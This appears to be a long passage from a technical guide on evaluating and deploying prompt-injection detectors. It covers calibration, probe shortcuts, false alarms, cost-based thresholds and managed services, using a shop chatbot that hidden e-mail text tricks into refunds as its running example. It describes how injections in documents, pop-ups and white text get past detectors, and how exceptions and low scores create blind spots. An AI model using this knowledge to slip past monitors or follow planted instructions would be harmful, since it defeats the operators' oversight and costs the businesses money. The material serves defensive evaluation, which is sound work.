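A detector's score is a reliable measure of confidence only if the detector is well *calibrated*, meaning that about 1% of the inputs that score 0.01 are attacks, and about 90% of those that score 0.9. Many operators rely on calibration when they take a score of 0.01 to mean that the input is almost certainly safe.

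Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested whether low scores deserve that trust when the attacks change. The study covers the same ProtectAI classifier and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. For each one, Biswas set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts in a public collection, then kept that threshold for every other kind of attack. The shares of attacks missed were:

| Kind of attack | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2, larger | Prompt Guard 2, smaller |
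|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Jailbreak | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Harmful content planted in a document | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Task-changing instruction hidden in a document | 69% | 69% | 97% |

A task-changing instruction makes the model do something other than its task, such as answering in emoji or in another language, without mentioning anything harmful. The detectors seem to react more to harmful wording than to the presence of an instruction. The coffee-machine e-mail, which politely describes a refund policy, is closer to the last row than to the jailbreaks. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise that its detector catches 99% of jailbreaks, and the shop would still learn very little about whether it catches e-mails like this one.

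To measure how harmless the missed attacks looked to a detector, Biswas defines *severity*. If a detector misses *m* attacks and gives them the scores *p*₁ to *pₘ*, then

*S* = (1/*m*) × Σ (1 − *pᵢ*)

Three missed attacks with scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 have a severity of 0.98. In the study, severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and kind of attack with at least ten misses.

This is less striking than it sounds, as Biswas admits. The thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, and a missed attack by definition scores below the threshold, so severity could not have been lower than 0.97. The scores are better evidence that these attacks were not near misses. Missed attacks scored about 0.001 to 0.007 on average, between two and thirty times below the threshold.

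The usual measure of calibration can hide this. *Expected calibration error* sorts inputs into groups by score, compares each group's average score with its share of attacks, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If one input in a thousand is an attack, a detector that gives every input a score of zero misses every attack but has a calibration error of only 0.001. On harmful content planted in documents, the larger Prompt Guard had a calibration error of 0.06, which looks good, but Biswas calculated an error of 0.91 for the attacks alone.

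That second figure, 0.91, counts any attack scored below 1 as an error. The detector gave most attacks very low scores, which an operator needs to know, but the figure doesn't show that the scores were miscalibrated in the ordinary sense. A weak but perfectly calibrated detector would also give low scores to attacks it couldn't tell from harmless text.

A detector's misses do harm only if the missed instructions work. Biswas ran the planted instructions on two small open models with no other defence, and about two in five succeeded. Those that a detector had missed succeeded about as often as those it had caught. The study's main weakness is that its documents come from a single benchmark and are short, with a median of 19 tokens. The shop's e-mails are longer, so the miss rates on them could be higher or lower.

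### Why reviewing the uncertain cases doesn't help

Having staff review inputs with intermediate scores would not have caught most of the attacks missed in Biswas's tests, because those attacks scored too low. Suppose the shop releases messages that score below 0.3, holds those above 0.8 and sends the rest to an employee. An attack that scores 0.005 is released without review.

Lowering the bottom of the review band to 0.001 would catch more of them, but harmless messages score that low too. The ProtectAI classifier scored harmless documents higher, on average, than documents with planted instructions (its AUROC was 0.42 to 0.44, and guessing gives 0.5). When Biswas reset each threshold to flag 1% of the harmless documents, the three detectors missed between 68% and 100% of the planted instructions. No review band can fix that, because the scores don't separate attacks from harmless text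 well enough. The shop would need a signal from outside this detector, such as whether the chatbot has proposed a refund.

### Good ranking with a bad threshold

Sometimes a detector's scores still separate attacks from harmless inputs, and only the threshold is wrong. Biswas also tried a small open language model as a judge. Its AUROC was 0.91 on task-changing instructions in documents, but with the threshold set on direct prompts, it missed 80% of the attacks while flagging only 0.1% of the harmless documents. The judge gave all of these documents lower scores, so the old threshold was too high. A lower one should have caught many more attacks with a tolerable number of false alarms.

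The two failures need different responses, and an operator can't tell from the miss rate alone which one occurred. It has to look at how the detector's scores for attacks and harmless inputs overlap on text like its own traffic.

Akinrele and Gowda designed their comparison of detectors around this gap between ranking and thresholds. They trained on three public collections of prompts and tested on three sets from other sources. One test set combined harmful requests with ordinary harmless instructions, another combined injections with hard benign prompts full of suspicious words, and the third was a more balanced set of injections. They did not use any of the test sets to train detectors, choose a model or set a threshold. They measured how well each detector ranked the prompts and how it performed at thresholds that allow few false positives.

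A high AUROC didn't guarantee good performance at those thresholds. The rule-based signals helped only slightly overall, but they improved results at low false-positive rates on some of the harder sets. Instead of comparing AUROCs, an operator should ask each supplier how many attacks its detector catches when it flags, say, one harmless input in a thousand, and whose data it was tested on.

### Tests that a detector can pass by cheating

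Even a test at the right threshold can still mislead if its attacks and harmless inputs differ in some irrelevant way. In the AgentDrift sessions, for example, the token "2026" revealed which ones were harmless. Kale and Vishwanath found a subtler case of this flaw in the standard way of testing activation probes, detectors that compute a score from a model's internal numbers.

In the standard test, an agent reads a tool output containing an injection at some point during a multi-step task. The probe has to distinguish that moment from the other moments of the same attacked run. But injections tend to arrive at similar points in a task, and they make the tool output longer. Kale and Vishwanath therefore built a detector that used no words or activations, only four numbers describing the position in the conversation and three giving lengths of text. In applications it had been trained on,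 it reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, almost as good as the real probes. In new applications, it reached 0.91 to 0.96.

So a high score on this test doesn't show that a probe detects injections. Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with its *clean twin*, the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. They also tried *look-alikes*, which replaced the attacker's request with a harmless notice but kept its formatting. At the default threshold of 0.5, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes in familiar applications. The probes had partly learned to flag a stage of the conversation and a style of formatting.

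To fix this, Kale and Vishwanath changed the training data. They added clean runs of the same tasks, which contain the twins, so that position no longer predicted the answer, and look-alikes so that formatting didn't either. They also included attacks in plain text. Part of the improvement comes from a change in how they fitted the probe, and the middle column below separates that effect from the effect of the new data. All figures are medians over six models in familiar applications.

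| | Standard probe | New fitting method, old data | New fitting method, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Harmless instructions to a person flagged | 90% | 81% | 33% |
| Successful attacks caught | 79% | 91% | 95% |

The last row uses a stricter threshold, which flags 1% of normal tool outputs. It shows that most of the gain in attacks caught came from the fitting method, while the new data mainly reduced false alarms. Clean examples helped most when they came from the same moments as the attacks. In a separate comparison, adding the twins alone cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the runs cut them only to 45%.

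The improvement carried over only partly to applications outside the probe's training data. False alarms stayed low, at 6% of clean twins and 10% of look-alikes, but at the default threshold the improved probe caught only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probe. When the threshold was set using the new application's own normal traffic, the improved probe caught 74% of successful attacks and the standard probe caught 87%, with a similar rate of false alarms. That threshold is strict enough to exclude most clean twins, so the standard probe's tendency to flag them matters less. An operator who can set the threshold using its own traffic therefore gains less from the new training data than the first results suggest.

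Training on look-alikes had a limit similar to the one in PIDS-Bench. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into attack formats that the added look-alikes hadn't used, the improved probe still flagged 49% of them in familiar applications. That was down from 92% without the added look-alikes, but well above the 11% for the format it was trained on. All the results come from one simulated environment that reuses the same attacker accounts, so a probe tested in familiar applications may have learned to recognise an account number.

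### What retraining on new attacks can cost

Attackers who adapt to a detector get past it more often than tests with fixed attacks suggest. One response is to retrain the detector on the new attacks. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* with a detector for *web agents*, programs that browse websites on a user's behalf. The attacks were deceptive pop-ups. An agent counted as compromised if it did what the attacker wanted, such as typing login details into the attacker's page or downloading a file.

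The detector was retrained on the benchmark's attack pages, and its false alarms were then measured on versions of the same pop-ups that had a legitimate notice and no malicious link. One type of agent receives only screenshots, and the other also receives a list of the buttons and fields on the page.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised, screenshots only | 91.5% | 0% |
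| Compromised, screenshots and page elements | 87.0% | 0% |
| Harmless pop-ups flagged, screenshots only | 1.1% | 38.9% |
| Harmless pop-ups flagged, screenshots and page elements | 1.1% | 76.7% |

The retrained detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups. It also flagged 42% to 46% of the harmless pop-ups from another benchmark, where the original detector had flagged none. If one page in ten shows a harmless pop-up, the retrained detector would interrupt at least 4% to 8% of page visits. The 0% is probably too optimistic for future attacks, since the training examples and the test attacks came from the same benchmark's pages.

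This result comes from one detector and one attempt at retraining, so it doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. Matched harmless examples, like those Kale and Vishwanath used, might have reduced the false alarms. Anyone who offers an operator a detector "updated against the latest attacks" should still supply its new false-positive rate, measured on harmless inputs that resemble those attacks.

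### A silent test on the operator's own traffic

In the most useful test, the operator runs the detector on its own live traffic without acting on the scores, as Anthropic did with its jailbreak classifiers. Customers notice nothing, and a bad detector wastes only computing time and the hours staff spend labeling. The detector also protects nobody during the test, so the shop has to keep its refund limit and other controls in place.

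Suppose the shop receives 100,000 messages a month and its staff can review 400 alerts. It runs the detector for two weeks and sets the threshold at the score that 0.4% of messages exceed. This method needs no examples of attacks, and Kale and Vishwanath set one of their thresholds similarly. The shop then freezes the threshold and the detector's version, and measures the results over the following month. Testing the threshold on the same messages used to choose it would make the results look better than they should.

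During that month the detector flags 400 messages. Staff label all of them, ideally without seeing the scores, and find 60 attacks, so precision is 15%. The other 340 are false alarms, which gives a false-positive rate of about 0.34%.

To estimate recall, staff also label a random sample of 3,000 of the 99,600 unflagged messages, and find one attack. Scaled up, that suggests about 33 missed attacks, so recall would be 60 / (60 + 33), or 65%. But an estimate that rests on a single attack is very uncertain, and the shop should calculate a *confidence interval*, a range of values that are reasonably consistent with the sample. The *Wilson interval* works well for rare events. If a share *p* of *n* labelled messages are attacks, the 95% interval runs between

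(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

Shire and Kim used it for their label check, where one disagreement in 200 gave a range of 0.1% to 2.8%. For the shop, one attack in 3,000 gives a range of about 0.006% to 0.19%, or between 6 and 188 missed attacks. Its results for the month are then:

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.34% | 0.31% to 0.38% |
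| Precision | 15% | 12% to 19% |
| Recall | 65% | 24% to 91% |

The shop now has a precise estimate of its false-positive rate but still knows very little about its recall. If staff labelled 12,000 unflagged messages and found four attacks, the range for recall would still be 41% to 82%. These ranges also assume that the attacks are independent. If one person sent 40 of the 60 attacks, the shop has seen far fewer kinds of attack than the count suggests, and the uncertainty is larger than the ranges show.

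The shop can estimate recall with less work. Staff can label every message that led the chatbot to propose a refund and only a sample of the rest, as long as they scale up each group separately. Sampling only scores just below the threshold could miss attacks like the ones Biswas missed, which scored far below it. The shop can also plant known injections in copies of its own e-mails and score each copy with and without the injection, on a test system where no refund can go out. The clean copies show whether the detector reacts to the injection or to the kind of e-mail. If the detector catches 90 of 100 injections, the interval for recall is 83% to 94%. That covers only the attacks the shop thought of, so it is best read as an upper limit.

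A silent test also gives the bank labels for the flagged payments, which it wouldn't get if it declined them. The payments go through unless the existing fraud model stops them, and cardholders' disputes later show which were fraudulent. Some real fraud gets through this way, so the bank might let only a small random share of the flagged payments through and ask the cardholder to confirm the others.

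Both organisations need to repeat the test when the supplier updates the detector, since a new version can change every score while the threshold stays the same. They should also repeat it when their traffic changes, for example when the shop starts selling in another country and the e-mails arrive in a new language.

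## What should a system do when the detector is unsure?

Suppose a detector flags a message that, judging by past alerts, has a 7% chance of being an attack. The operator can let the message through, block it or have someone review it. The best choice depends on how much harm would come from letting an attack through compared with blocking a legitimate message.

### Comparing expected costs

Let *p* be the probability that an input is an attack, *L* the loss if an attack gets through, *c* the cost of blocking a harmless input, and *h* the cost of a review. If reviewers are accurate and prompt, the expected costs are:

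- allow: *pL*
- block: (1 − *p*)*c*
- review: *h*

Take *p* = 7%, the precision in the earlier example of a million inputs a day, with *L* = £500 and *h* = £3.

| Cost of blocking a harmless input | Allow | Block | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | £35 | **£1.86** | £3 |
| £50 | £35 | £46.50 | **£3** |

Blocking a harmless message might cost £2 if the shop asks the sender to use a web form instead, and £50 if the shop cancels an order and loses a customer. In the first case the shop should block every flagged message automatically, even though 93% of them are harmless. For each 1,000 flagged messages, that would inconvenience 930 honest people at a total cost of £1,860, while letting all the messages through would lose £35,000 to 70 attackers. Low precision rules out automatic action only when false alarms are expensive, as in the second case, where they would cost £46,500.

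If the only options are to allow or block, blocking is cheaper when

*p* > 1 / (1 + *L*/*c*)

This gives a threshold of 0.4% when a wrongful block costs £2 and 9.1% when it costs £50. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, use this rule for filters that check documents before a language model reads them, and credit it to much older work on decisions with unequal costs. If inputs can also be sent for review, the operator should allow those with an attack probability below *h*/*L*, block those above 1 − *h*/*c* and review the rest. At *c* = £50, the operator reviews everything between 0.6% and 94%. At *c* = £2, review is never the cheapest option, because it costs more than a wrongful block.

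These limits vary widely between applications. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies a similar rule to content moderation and sets the cost of a human review at about 0.64 of the cost of a mistake. At that ratio, a review is worthwhile only if the model is more than 64% likely to be wrong. An operator therefore shouldn't copy a review threshold from someone else's system. Yet none of the document filters that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed sets its threshold by how much harm a mistake would do. Most use a fixed number or a percentile of harmless documents' scores.

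The rule also helps when there are too few reviewers, as there would be for the 13,600 daily alerts in the earlier example. A review saves the most when allowing and blocking would cost about the same, which happens at a *p* of about 9% when *c* = £50. The shop should therefore use its limited reviews on inputs with *p* near 9%, and automatically block those that are almost certainly attacks.

### What if the numbers are wrong?

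The 7% is an average over all alerts. Using a separate *p* for each input would be better, but only if the detector's scores are calibrated for live traffic. Kumar and Sahaym identify calibration as the assumption that fails in their tests. They calibrated their detector on data in which 34% of documents were malicious, then ran it on data where the share ranged from 9% to 75%.

An operator can correct for a different base rate by adjusting the odds:

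live odds = odds from the score × (live base-rate odds / test base-rate odds)

Suppose a detector calibrated on a test set that was half attacks gives a message a score of 0.9, or odds of 9:1. If only one live message in a thousand is an attack, the corrected odds are 9:999, or a probability of about 0.9%. If allowing an attack costs £500, the expected cost of allowing this message falls from £450 to about £4.50. This correction assumes that live attacks and harmless messages still look like those in the test set. It also doesn't help catch attacks that the detector confidently scores as harmless.

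Sometimes the exact threshold hardly matters. In 12 of 26 test conditions, Kumar and Sahaym's cost-based threshold changed no decisions, because nearly all the detector's scores were close to the minimum or maximum.

The loss *L* is hard to estimate, since it might include a stolen refund, the time spent investigating and the attacker's next ten attempts. But the operator often needs only a rough figure. At *p* = 7%, reviewing is cheaper than allowing whenever *L* is above £43 (*h*/*p*), so the decision is the same whether the loss is £300 or £3,000.

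The monitor should do this arithmetic in ordinary code, not with a language model. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) reports that models prompted to compare the cost of an error with the cost of escalating still made mistakes. A small model fine-tuned on worked calculations made almost none, even on a dataset it hadn't trained on. However, the tasks supplied the model's accuracy, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to estimate *p*.

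### Reviewers make mistakes too

If reviewers miss a share *m* of attacks and wrongly block a share *w* of harmless inputs, a review costs

*h* + *pmL* + (1 − *p*)*wc*

With *m* = 10%, *w* = 5% and *c* = £50, that is about £8.80. Review is still much cheaper than allowing (£35) or blocking (£46.50), so moderately careless staff don't change the decision.

In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 as an automatic reviewer behind three faster prompt-injection detectors. They set its threshold to avoid missing attacks. On the data used to set that threshold, the reviewer caught every attack but also flagged 98.6% of harmless inputs. At that error rate, a review in the example above would cost about £49, which is more than blocking the input without a review.

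On 47,611 new examples, the detectors sent their least certain cases to the reviewer first. To reduce missed attacks to 1%, each detector had to send about 92% of all inputs for review, and the combined system still blocked 41% to 46% of the harmless ones. Lan and colleagues assigned a cost of 1 to a false alarm, 100 to a missed attack and 0.5 to a review, which made the average cost 1.35 to 1.39 per input. Blocking every input without a detector would have cost only 0.12 per input, because 88% of the examples were attacks. Live traffic contains a far smaller share of attacks, and Lan and colleagues warn against applying their costs to it. But any operator can make the same comparison to check whether a detection system is worth running, which it isn't if it costs more than a simple policy such as blocking everything.

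A review option can also make a detector's false-positive rate look better than it is. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own defence for software that connects language models to tools. Its false-positive rate was 1.51% counting only refusals and 11.70% when requests referred to a person were also counted. The defence referred 68.5% of the 5,000 test requests, most of which were attacks.

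Live traffic would produce fewer referrals, but the two false-positive rates imply that about 10% of harmless requests went to review. At that rate, a shop with 100,000 messages a month would have to review about 10,000. Before buying a detector with a "review" setting, an operator should ask what share of harmless inputs it sends to review.

### Responses between allowing and blocking

Many responses are milder than blocking the input. OWASP recommends choosing among them based on the detector's confidence, the type of threat and the possible impact. When confidence is low or the impact is negligible, a log entry may be enough.

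| Response | Example | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for confirmation | The bank asks the cardholder to approve a payment in the app | Yes, the payment continues once the cardholder approves it |
| Remove the suspect passage | The chatbot reads an e-mail without its white text | Yes, if the monitor keeps the original, but not a reply already sent |
| Answer without tools | The chatbot explains the refund policy but can't pay or open web pages | Yes, staff can pay later |
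| Slow the account | A customer can send one message a minute | Yes, apart from the lost time |
| Hold for a person | A refund waits until an employee has checked it | Yes, unless the delay itself does harm |
| Suspend the account | The customer can't use the chatbot | Partly, since the customer may leave |

Letting an attack through is often harder to undo than any of these. The shop can pay a delayed refund tomorrow, but it probably can't recover money from a thief or take back personal data sent to a stranger. The operator therefore has a good reason to prefer a reversible response while finding out more.

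A response that prevents a share *s* of the loss and costs each harmless sender *k* has an expected cost of

*p*(1 − *s*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*k*

Suppose asking for confirmation stops 80% of fraudulent payments and costs an honest cardholder 50p in annoyance, while declining an honest payment costs £50. At *p* = 7% and *L* = £500, confirmation costs £7.47 per flagged payment, compared with £35 for approving and £46.50 for declining. The £3 review would cost less, but it isn't an option for a payment at the till.

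Confirmation works only if it reaches someone who would refuse a fraudulent request. The cardholder has good reason to reject a thief's payment. But the person who wrote the coffee-machine e-mail would confirm the £180 refund, and so might an honest customer who stands to gain from text hidden on a tracking page, so the shop should ask an employee instead. If it suspects that someone is impersonating a customer, it can contact the real customer through the address or phone number on the account.

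*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) recommends similar callbacks against faked voices and video. It describes an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive that failed when the person on the other end asked a question only the real executive could answer.

Removing a passage is risky because the detector may cut the wrong one. If the detector deletes an honest customer's quotation from last year's policy, the chatbot may give a confident answer to a question the customer didn't ask. The chatbot should say it has ignored part of the message.

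Even if the system answers without tools, the wording of its answer can still do harm. OWASP's examples of prompt injection include chatbots tricked into making legally binding statements, so a reply that promises a refund could cost money even if the chatbot can't pay it. The software around the model should turn off the tools, because a model that is following an attacker's instructions can't be relied on to restrict itself.

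Slowing an account mostly helps against attacks that need many attempts, and does nothing against an injection that works the first time. In OWASP's example, an attack of 10,000 queries takes about seven days at one query a minute, which gives staff time to notice.

If a system holds an input for a person to review, it needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody reviews the input in time. OWASP also warns of approval fatigue, in which people start approving everything because most requests are harmless. So the shop should hold only the few actions that could do serious damage.

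### Checking only consequential actions

Most messages to the shop ask about opening hours or late parcels and can't do much harm. An attacker who wants money has to get the chatbot to propose a refund, so attacks make up a larger share of proposed refunds than of messages. Ho and colleagues point out that checking only high-value decisions, such as refunds, raises the base rate of attacks and therefore the precision.

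Suppose 100 of the shop's 100,000 monthly messages are attacks. The chatbot proposes 4,000 refunds, 80 of them because of an attack. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would do as follows:

| Where the shop checks | Base rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every message | 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Proposed refunds only | 2% | 72 | 39 | 65% |

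The same detector raises fewer false alarms in the second row because the shop no longer runs it on 96,000 messages that could have done little harm. The gain may be smaller in practice, because honest refund requests look more like attacks than questions about opening hours do. If the false-positive rate on refund requests were 5%, precision would be 27%. The check would also miss attacks with other aims, such as extracting customer data, so the shop needs another check before the chatbot sends personal information.

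Checking a proposed refund against the order record also works when the detector gives the e-mail a very low score.

An intervention also has to come early enough to stop the attack. Ho and colleagues define the *decision margin* as the time of the decision minus the time of the intervention. If the refund would leave at 14:03:10 and the check stops it at 14:03:08, the margin is two seconds. An alert at 14:03:12 has a negative margin and is too late to prevent the refund, however accurate it is. Ho and colleagues therefore propose measuring the share of attacks a defence prevents and the share of harmless interactions it leaves alone. They also recommend a comparison group without the defence, because some attacks would fail anyway. They haven't yet tested their framework on real attacks.

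### Using the response to correct the input check

The model's answer gives the operator a second chance to judge an uncertain input. Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested a defence with three layers on systems that answer questions from retrieved documents:

1. A filter compares each passage with known harmless and malicious passages and searches it for suspicious phrases.
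2. The prompt marks where each document starts and ends, and tells the model to treat the contents as reference material, not instructions.
3. A final check examines the answer. It compares features such as length and tone with what the question should produce, and a small trained model looks for signs of an attack.

They ran 847 attacks and 500 harmless passages on seven models:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless passages flagged | Task performance (no defence = 100%) |
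|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Filter | 41.0% | 8.2% | 97.1% |
| Filter and marked prompt | 23.4% | 6.4% | 95.8% |
| All three layers | 8.7% | 5.7% | 94.3% |

The false-positive rate fell when Ramakrishnan and Balaji added layers, although it usually rises because each layer can block something the others would have allowed. They report that most false alarms came from harmless text that resembled instructions, such as technical documentation, and that checking the answer let the system recover from an overly strict filter. If a manual full of commands leads only to an ordinary answer about the manual, the system can release that answer. This works only if the first layer marks a passage as suspicious without discarding it. It is less clear why false alarms also fell when they added the marked prompt, which changes only how the model receives the text.

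A false-positive rate of 5.7% is still high. If one passage in a thousand were malicious, fewer than 2% of alerts would be correct even if the defence flagged every attack. The rate was measured on only 500 harmless passages, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 8%. All the attacks were in English, none were adapted to the defence, and the models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, are now several generations old. The 8.7% success rate therefore shouldn't be used to predict how a current chatbot would perform. The design is more useful than the numbers, particularly for a chatbot whose answers are easy to check against an order record.

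### Exceptions that become blind spots

When a detector keeps flagging the same harmless thing, staff usually add an exception. Each exception may be sensible, but they can pile up. *The Exclusion Ratchet* examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for finding attacks in computer logs, and found that maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years. Exceptions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one covering an attack technique, so maintainers don't seem to have reviewed the riskiest ones first.

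Exceptions probably stay in place because people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exception prevents that alert. In one case, a maintainer excluded everything under the "Program Files" folder and left a comment telling users to replace the exception with the specific programs they ran. The exception was unchanged three and a half years later.

Some exceptions are also easy to exploit. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of those based on file locations just by choosing a suitable filename. The study didn't check whether attackers do this, and it covers shared rules for ordinary computer logs, so the figures may not apply to monitors of AI systems. But exceptions in an input monitor have the same weakness if they depend on something the attacker can write.

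An exception for e-mails with "newsletter" in the subject line, for example, would let anyone turn off the shop's white-text rule by adding that word. Exempting one supplier, whose identity the mail server has verified, from that rule alone is safer. *The Exclusion Ratchet* recommends checking how broad an exception is and whether an attacker could satisfy it before adding it, and giving it an expiry or review date. Of the file-location exceptions, 12.3% were both broad and open to anyone, and those are the ones to review first.

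The shop could also have staff read a small random sample of exempted messages each month, to partly replace the alerts the exception removed. After each change, it could rerun its collection of known injections to see whether a new exception lets any of them through.

### When to restrict the system instead

Some attacks could cause losses too large to rely on a detector alone. In the million-input example, about one released input in 20,000 was still an attack. At a loss of £500 per attack, the expected cost is about 2.5p per released input, which most operators would accept. If an attack could instead leak the whole customer database and cost £1 million, the expected cost would be about £51 per released input. Reviewing every input at £3 each would be cheaper for any loss above about £59,000, but nobody can review a million inputs a day, so the shop should remove the chatbot's access to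 the full database.

The same applies when the operator doesn't know how many attacks the detector misses. After the shop's silent test, the detector's recall could still be anywhere between 24% and 91%, and new kinds of attack could push it lower. At thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless inputs, the four detectors that Lan and colleagues compared caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks. If the detector could cause an unacceptable loss by catching nothing for a week, the operator should reduce what the system can do, whatever the detector's test results.

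OWASP gives similar advice on prompt injection. Only the first two of its seven layers of protection are meant to make the model resist attacks or to filter them out. The other five limit the harm, on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. They include giving the system only the rights of the user it is serving, narrowing these to the task, and granting each right only when it is needed. For example, the shop could withdraw the refund function as soon as the chatbot opens an outside web page.

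The system could also separate reading from acting. One model would read the e-mail and return only an order number and a type of complaint from a fixed list. Ordinary software would then look up the order and decide whether a refund is due. An injection could still make the model return the wrong order number, but it couldn't change the refund policy.

Limiting refund amounts also reduces the expected loss from a flagged message. If the chatbot can refund at most £30, that loss falls from £35 to £2.10, which is less than the £3 cost of a review. The shop could then let these messages through without review, even though it suspects some are attacks. It would also need limits per customer and per day.

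The bank has fewer options, since it can't stop customers from making payments. Restricting all payments would also inconvenience every honest customer. If one payment in a thousand is an attack and each attack costs £500, the average expected loss is 50p per payment, so even a restriction that stopped every attack wouldn't be worthwhile if customers would value the inconvenience at more than 50p per payment. Among first payments to a new recipient from an unfamiliar device, 2% might be attacks, which would raise the expected loss to £10 per payment and make a delay of a few hours or a low initial limit much easier to justify.

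## What does a managed detection service do, and what can it not see?

The shop and the bank can buy much of this detection instead of building it. Companies sell three different things under names such as "AI firewall", "guardrails" and "AI detection and response": a detector that the customer's software calls over a network, a gateway that inspects and blocks traffic, and a staffed service whose analysts triage alerts and respond to attacks. Customers who buy only a detector or a gateway still have to review the alerts themselves.

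### A detector, a gateway or a team of analysts

To use a *detector called over a network*, the shop's software sends a text to the provider and gets back a score or a verdict. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and Microsoft's Prompt Shields are examples. Agent Security Index's directory *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* lists both among 17 tools, five of which are open source or have an open-source edition. The shop chooses which texts to send, so it can include e-mails and tracking pages. It also picks the threshold from the settings the provider offers, and its own code does any blocking. The provider doesn't learn whether a flagged message was an attack unless the shop reports back.

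A *gateway* stands in the path of the traffic. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) announced one on 11 March. It is part of the company's reverse proxy, a set of servers that receive visitors' requests and pass them on to the customer's site. The gateway scores each prompt from 1 to 99, where a low score means a likely injection, and the customer writes rules that log, challenge or block prompts. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* advises customers to start by logging prompts that score below a threshold such as 40, then review and label the flagged prompts, adjust the threshold, and switch to blocking once they trust it.

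According to the documentation page *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score*, a score of 100 means that Cloudflare didn't score the request. This can easily happen, because Cloudflare scans only requests in JSON format sent to addresses labelled as belonging to a language model. A rule that blocks scores below 20 lets every unscored request through, and someone reading the logs quickly may mistake 100 for the safest score.

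A *staffed service* adds people to review alerts. Cybanetix launched one for AI systems in June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Cybanetix unveils Managed AI Service to secure users, models, and agents*, the company runs a round-the-clock security operations centre on software from four other firms (Noma, SentinelOne, Microsoft and Exabeam). Its analysts triage and escalate alerts, and containment can range from notifying the customer to blocking traffic. Cybanetix also offers to configure the software, so its staff would probably set many of the alert thresholds. A provider that reviews alerts for a fixed fee has a reason to set thresholds high, because every false alarm costs it money and the customer can't easily see which attacks it misses.

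Cybanetix claims that the service can respond to alerts in under 15 minutes. A buyer should ask whether "respond" means an analyst has opened the alert or somebody has stopped the attack. Either way, 15 minutes is too slow to prevent a refund that the chatbot pays within seconds. If an attacker obtained a £30 refund every minute, the shop could lose £450 before the response. The analysts could still stop further refunds and find out how the attack worked.

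One brand can cover all three types. CrowdStrike (2025) released its Falcon AI Detection and Response software in December 2025. In September 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) introduced its successor, Falcon Guardian, which uses software on laptops and other devices to link a prompt to the tool calls and system actions that follow. The same announcement listed an AI gateway and a 24-hour staffed service, but SiliconANGLE reported that neither was available yet. The gateway was in pre-beta and due the next quarter. The staffed service was due later in the current quarter, so a company that bought Guardian in September would still have had to review its own alerts.

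| | Detector called over a network | Gateway | Staffed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | The customer, within the provider's settings | The customer, on the provider's scale | Often the provider, with the customer's agreement |
| Who has access to the data? | The provider, for each text the customer sends | The provider, for every request | The provider's analysts and its software suppliers |
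| Who labels the outcomes? | The customer | The customer, from the logs | The provider's analysts, but only the customer knows the final loss |
| Who may block? | The customer's own software | The gateway, under the customer's rules | The analysts, as far as the customer has authorised them |

### How good are the products?

On its product page, CrowdStrike claims to detect 99% of prompt attacks and to take at most 100 milliseconds. Readers can't judge the 99% figure without the false-positive rate at the same threshold and a description of the attacks. In a data sheet for its staffed service, *Falcon Complete*, CrowdStrike claims that its AI agents triage alerts with more than 98% accuracy. Accuracy is a poor measure when real attacks are rare. If only 1% of alerts were real, an agent that dismissed every alert would be 99% accurate.

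There are a few outside tests. Sendín (2026), in *Inside AI Guardrails*, compared four commercial detectors for the consultancy ML6 on about 80,000 Dutch prompts, 37% of them harmful. Each detector ran at or near its default settings. The last column below shows the precision that the formula gives when one message in a thousand is an attack.

| Product | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision in the test | Precision at a 0.1% base rate |
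|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 32.7% | 6.9% | 73.7% | 0.5% |
| Microsoft | 63.8% | 10.9% | 77.6% | 0.6% |
| Cisco | 84.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% | 0.9% |
| Google | 84.6% | 15.5% | 76.3% | 0.5% |

If the shop received 100,000 messages a month and 100 of them were attacks, Cisco's detector, which had the best F1 score of the four, would raise about 84 true alerts and 8,900 false ones. The shop might get fewer false alerts than this, because the test deliberately included ambiguous prompts and the shop could adjust the settings. ML6 compiled the prompts itself, and Sendín's biography mentions past collaboration with Cisco, so someone else needs to confirm the ranking. The high false-positive rates are harder to dismiss, because all four products had them.

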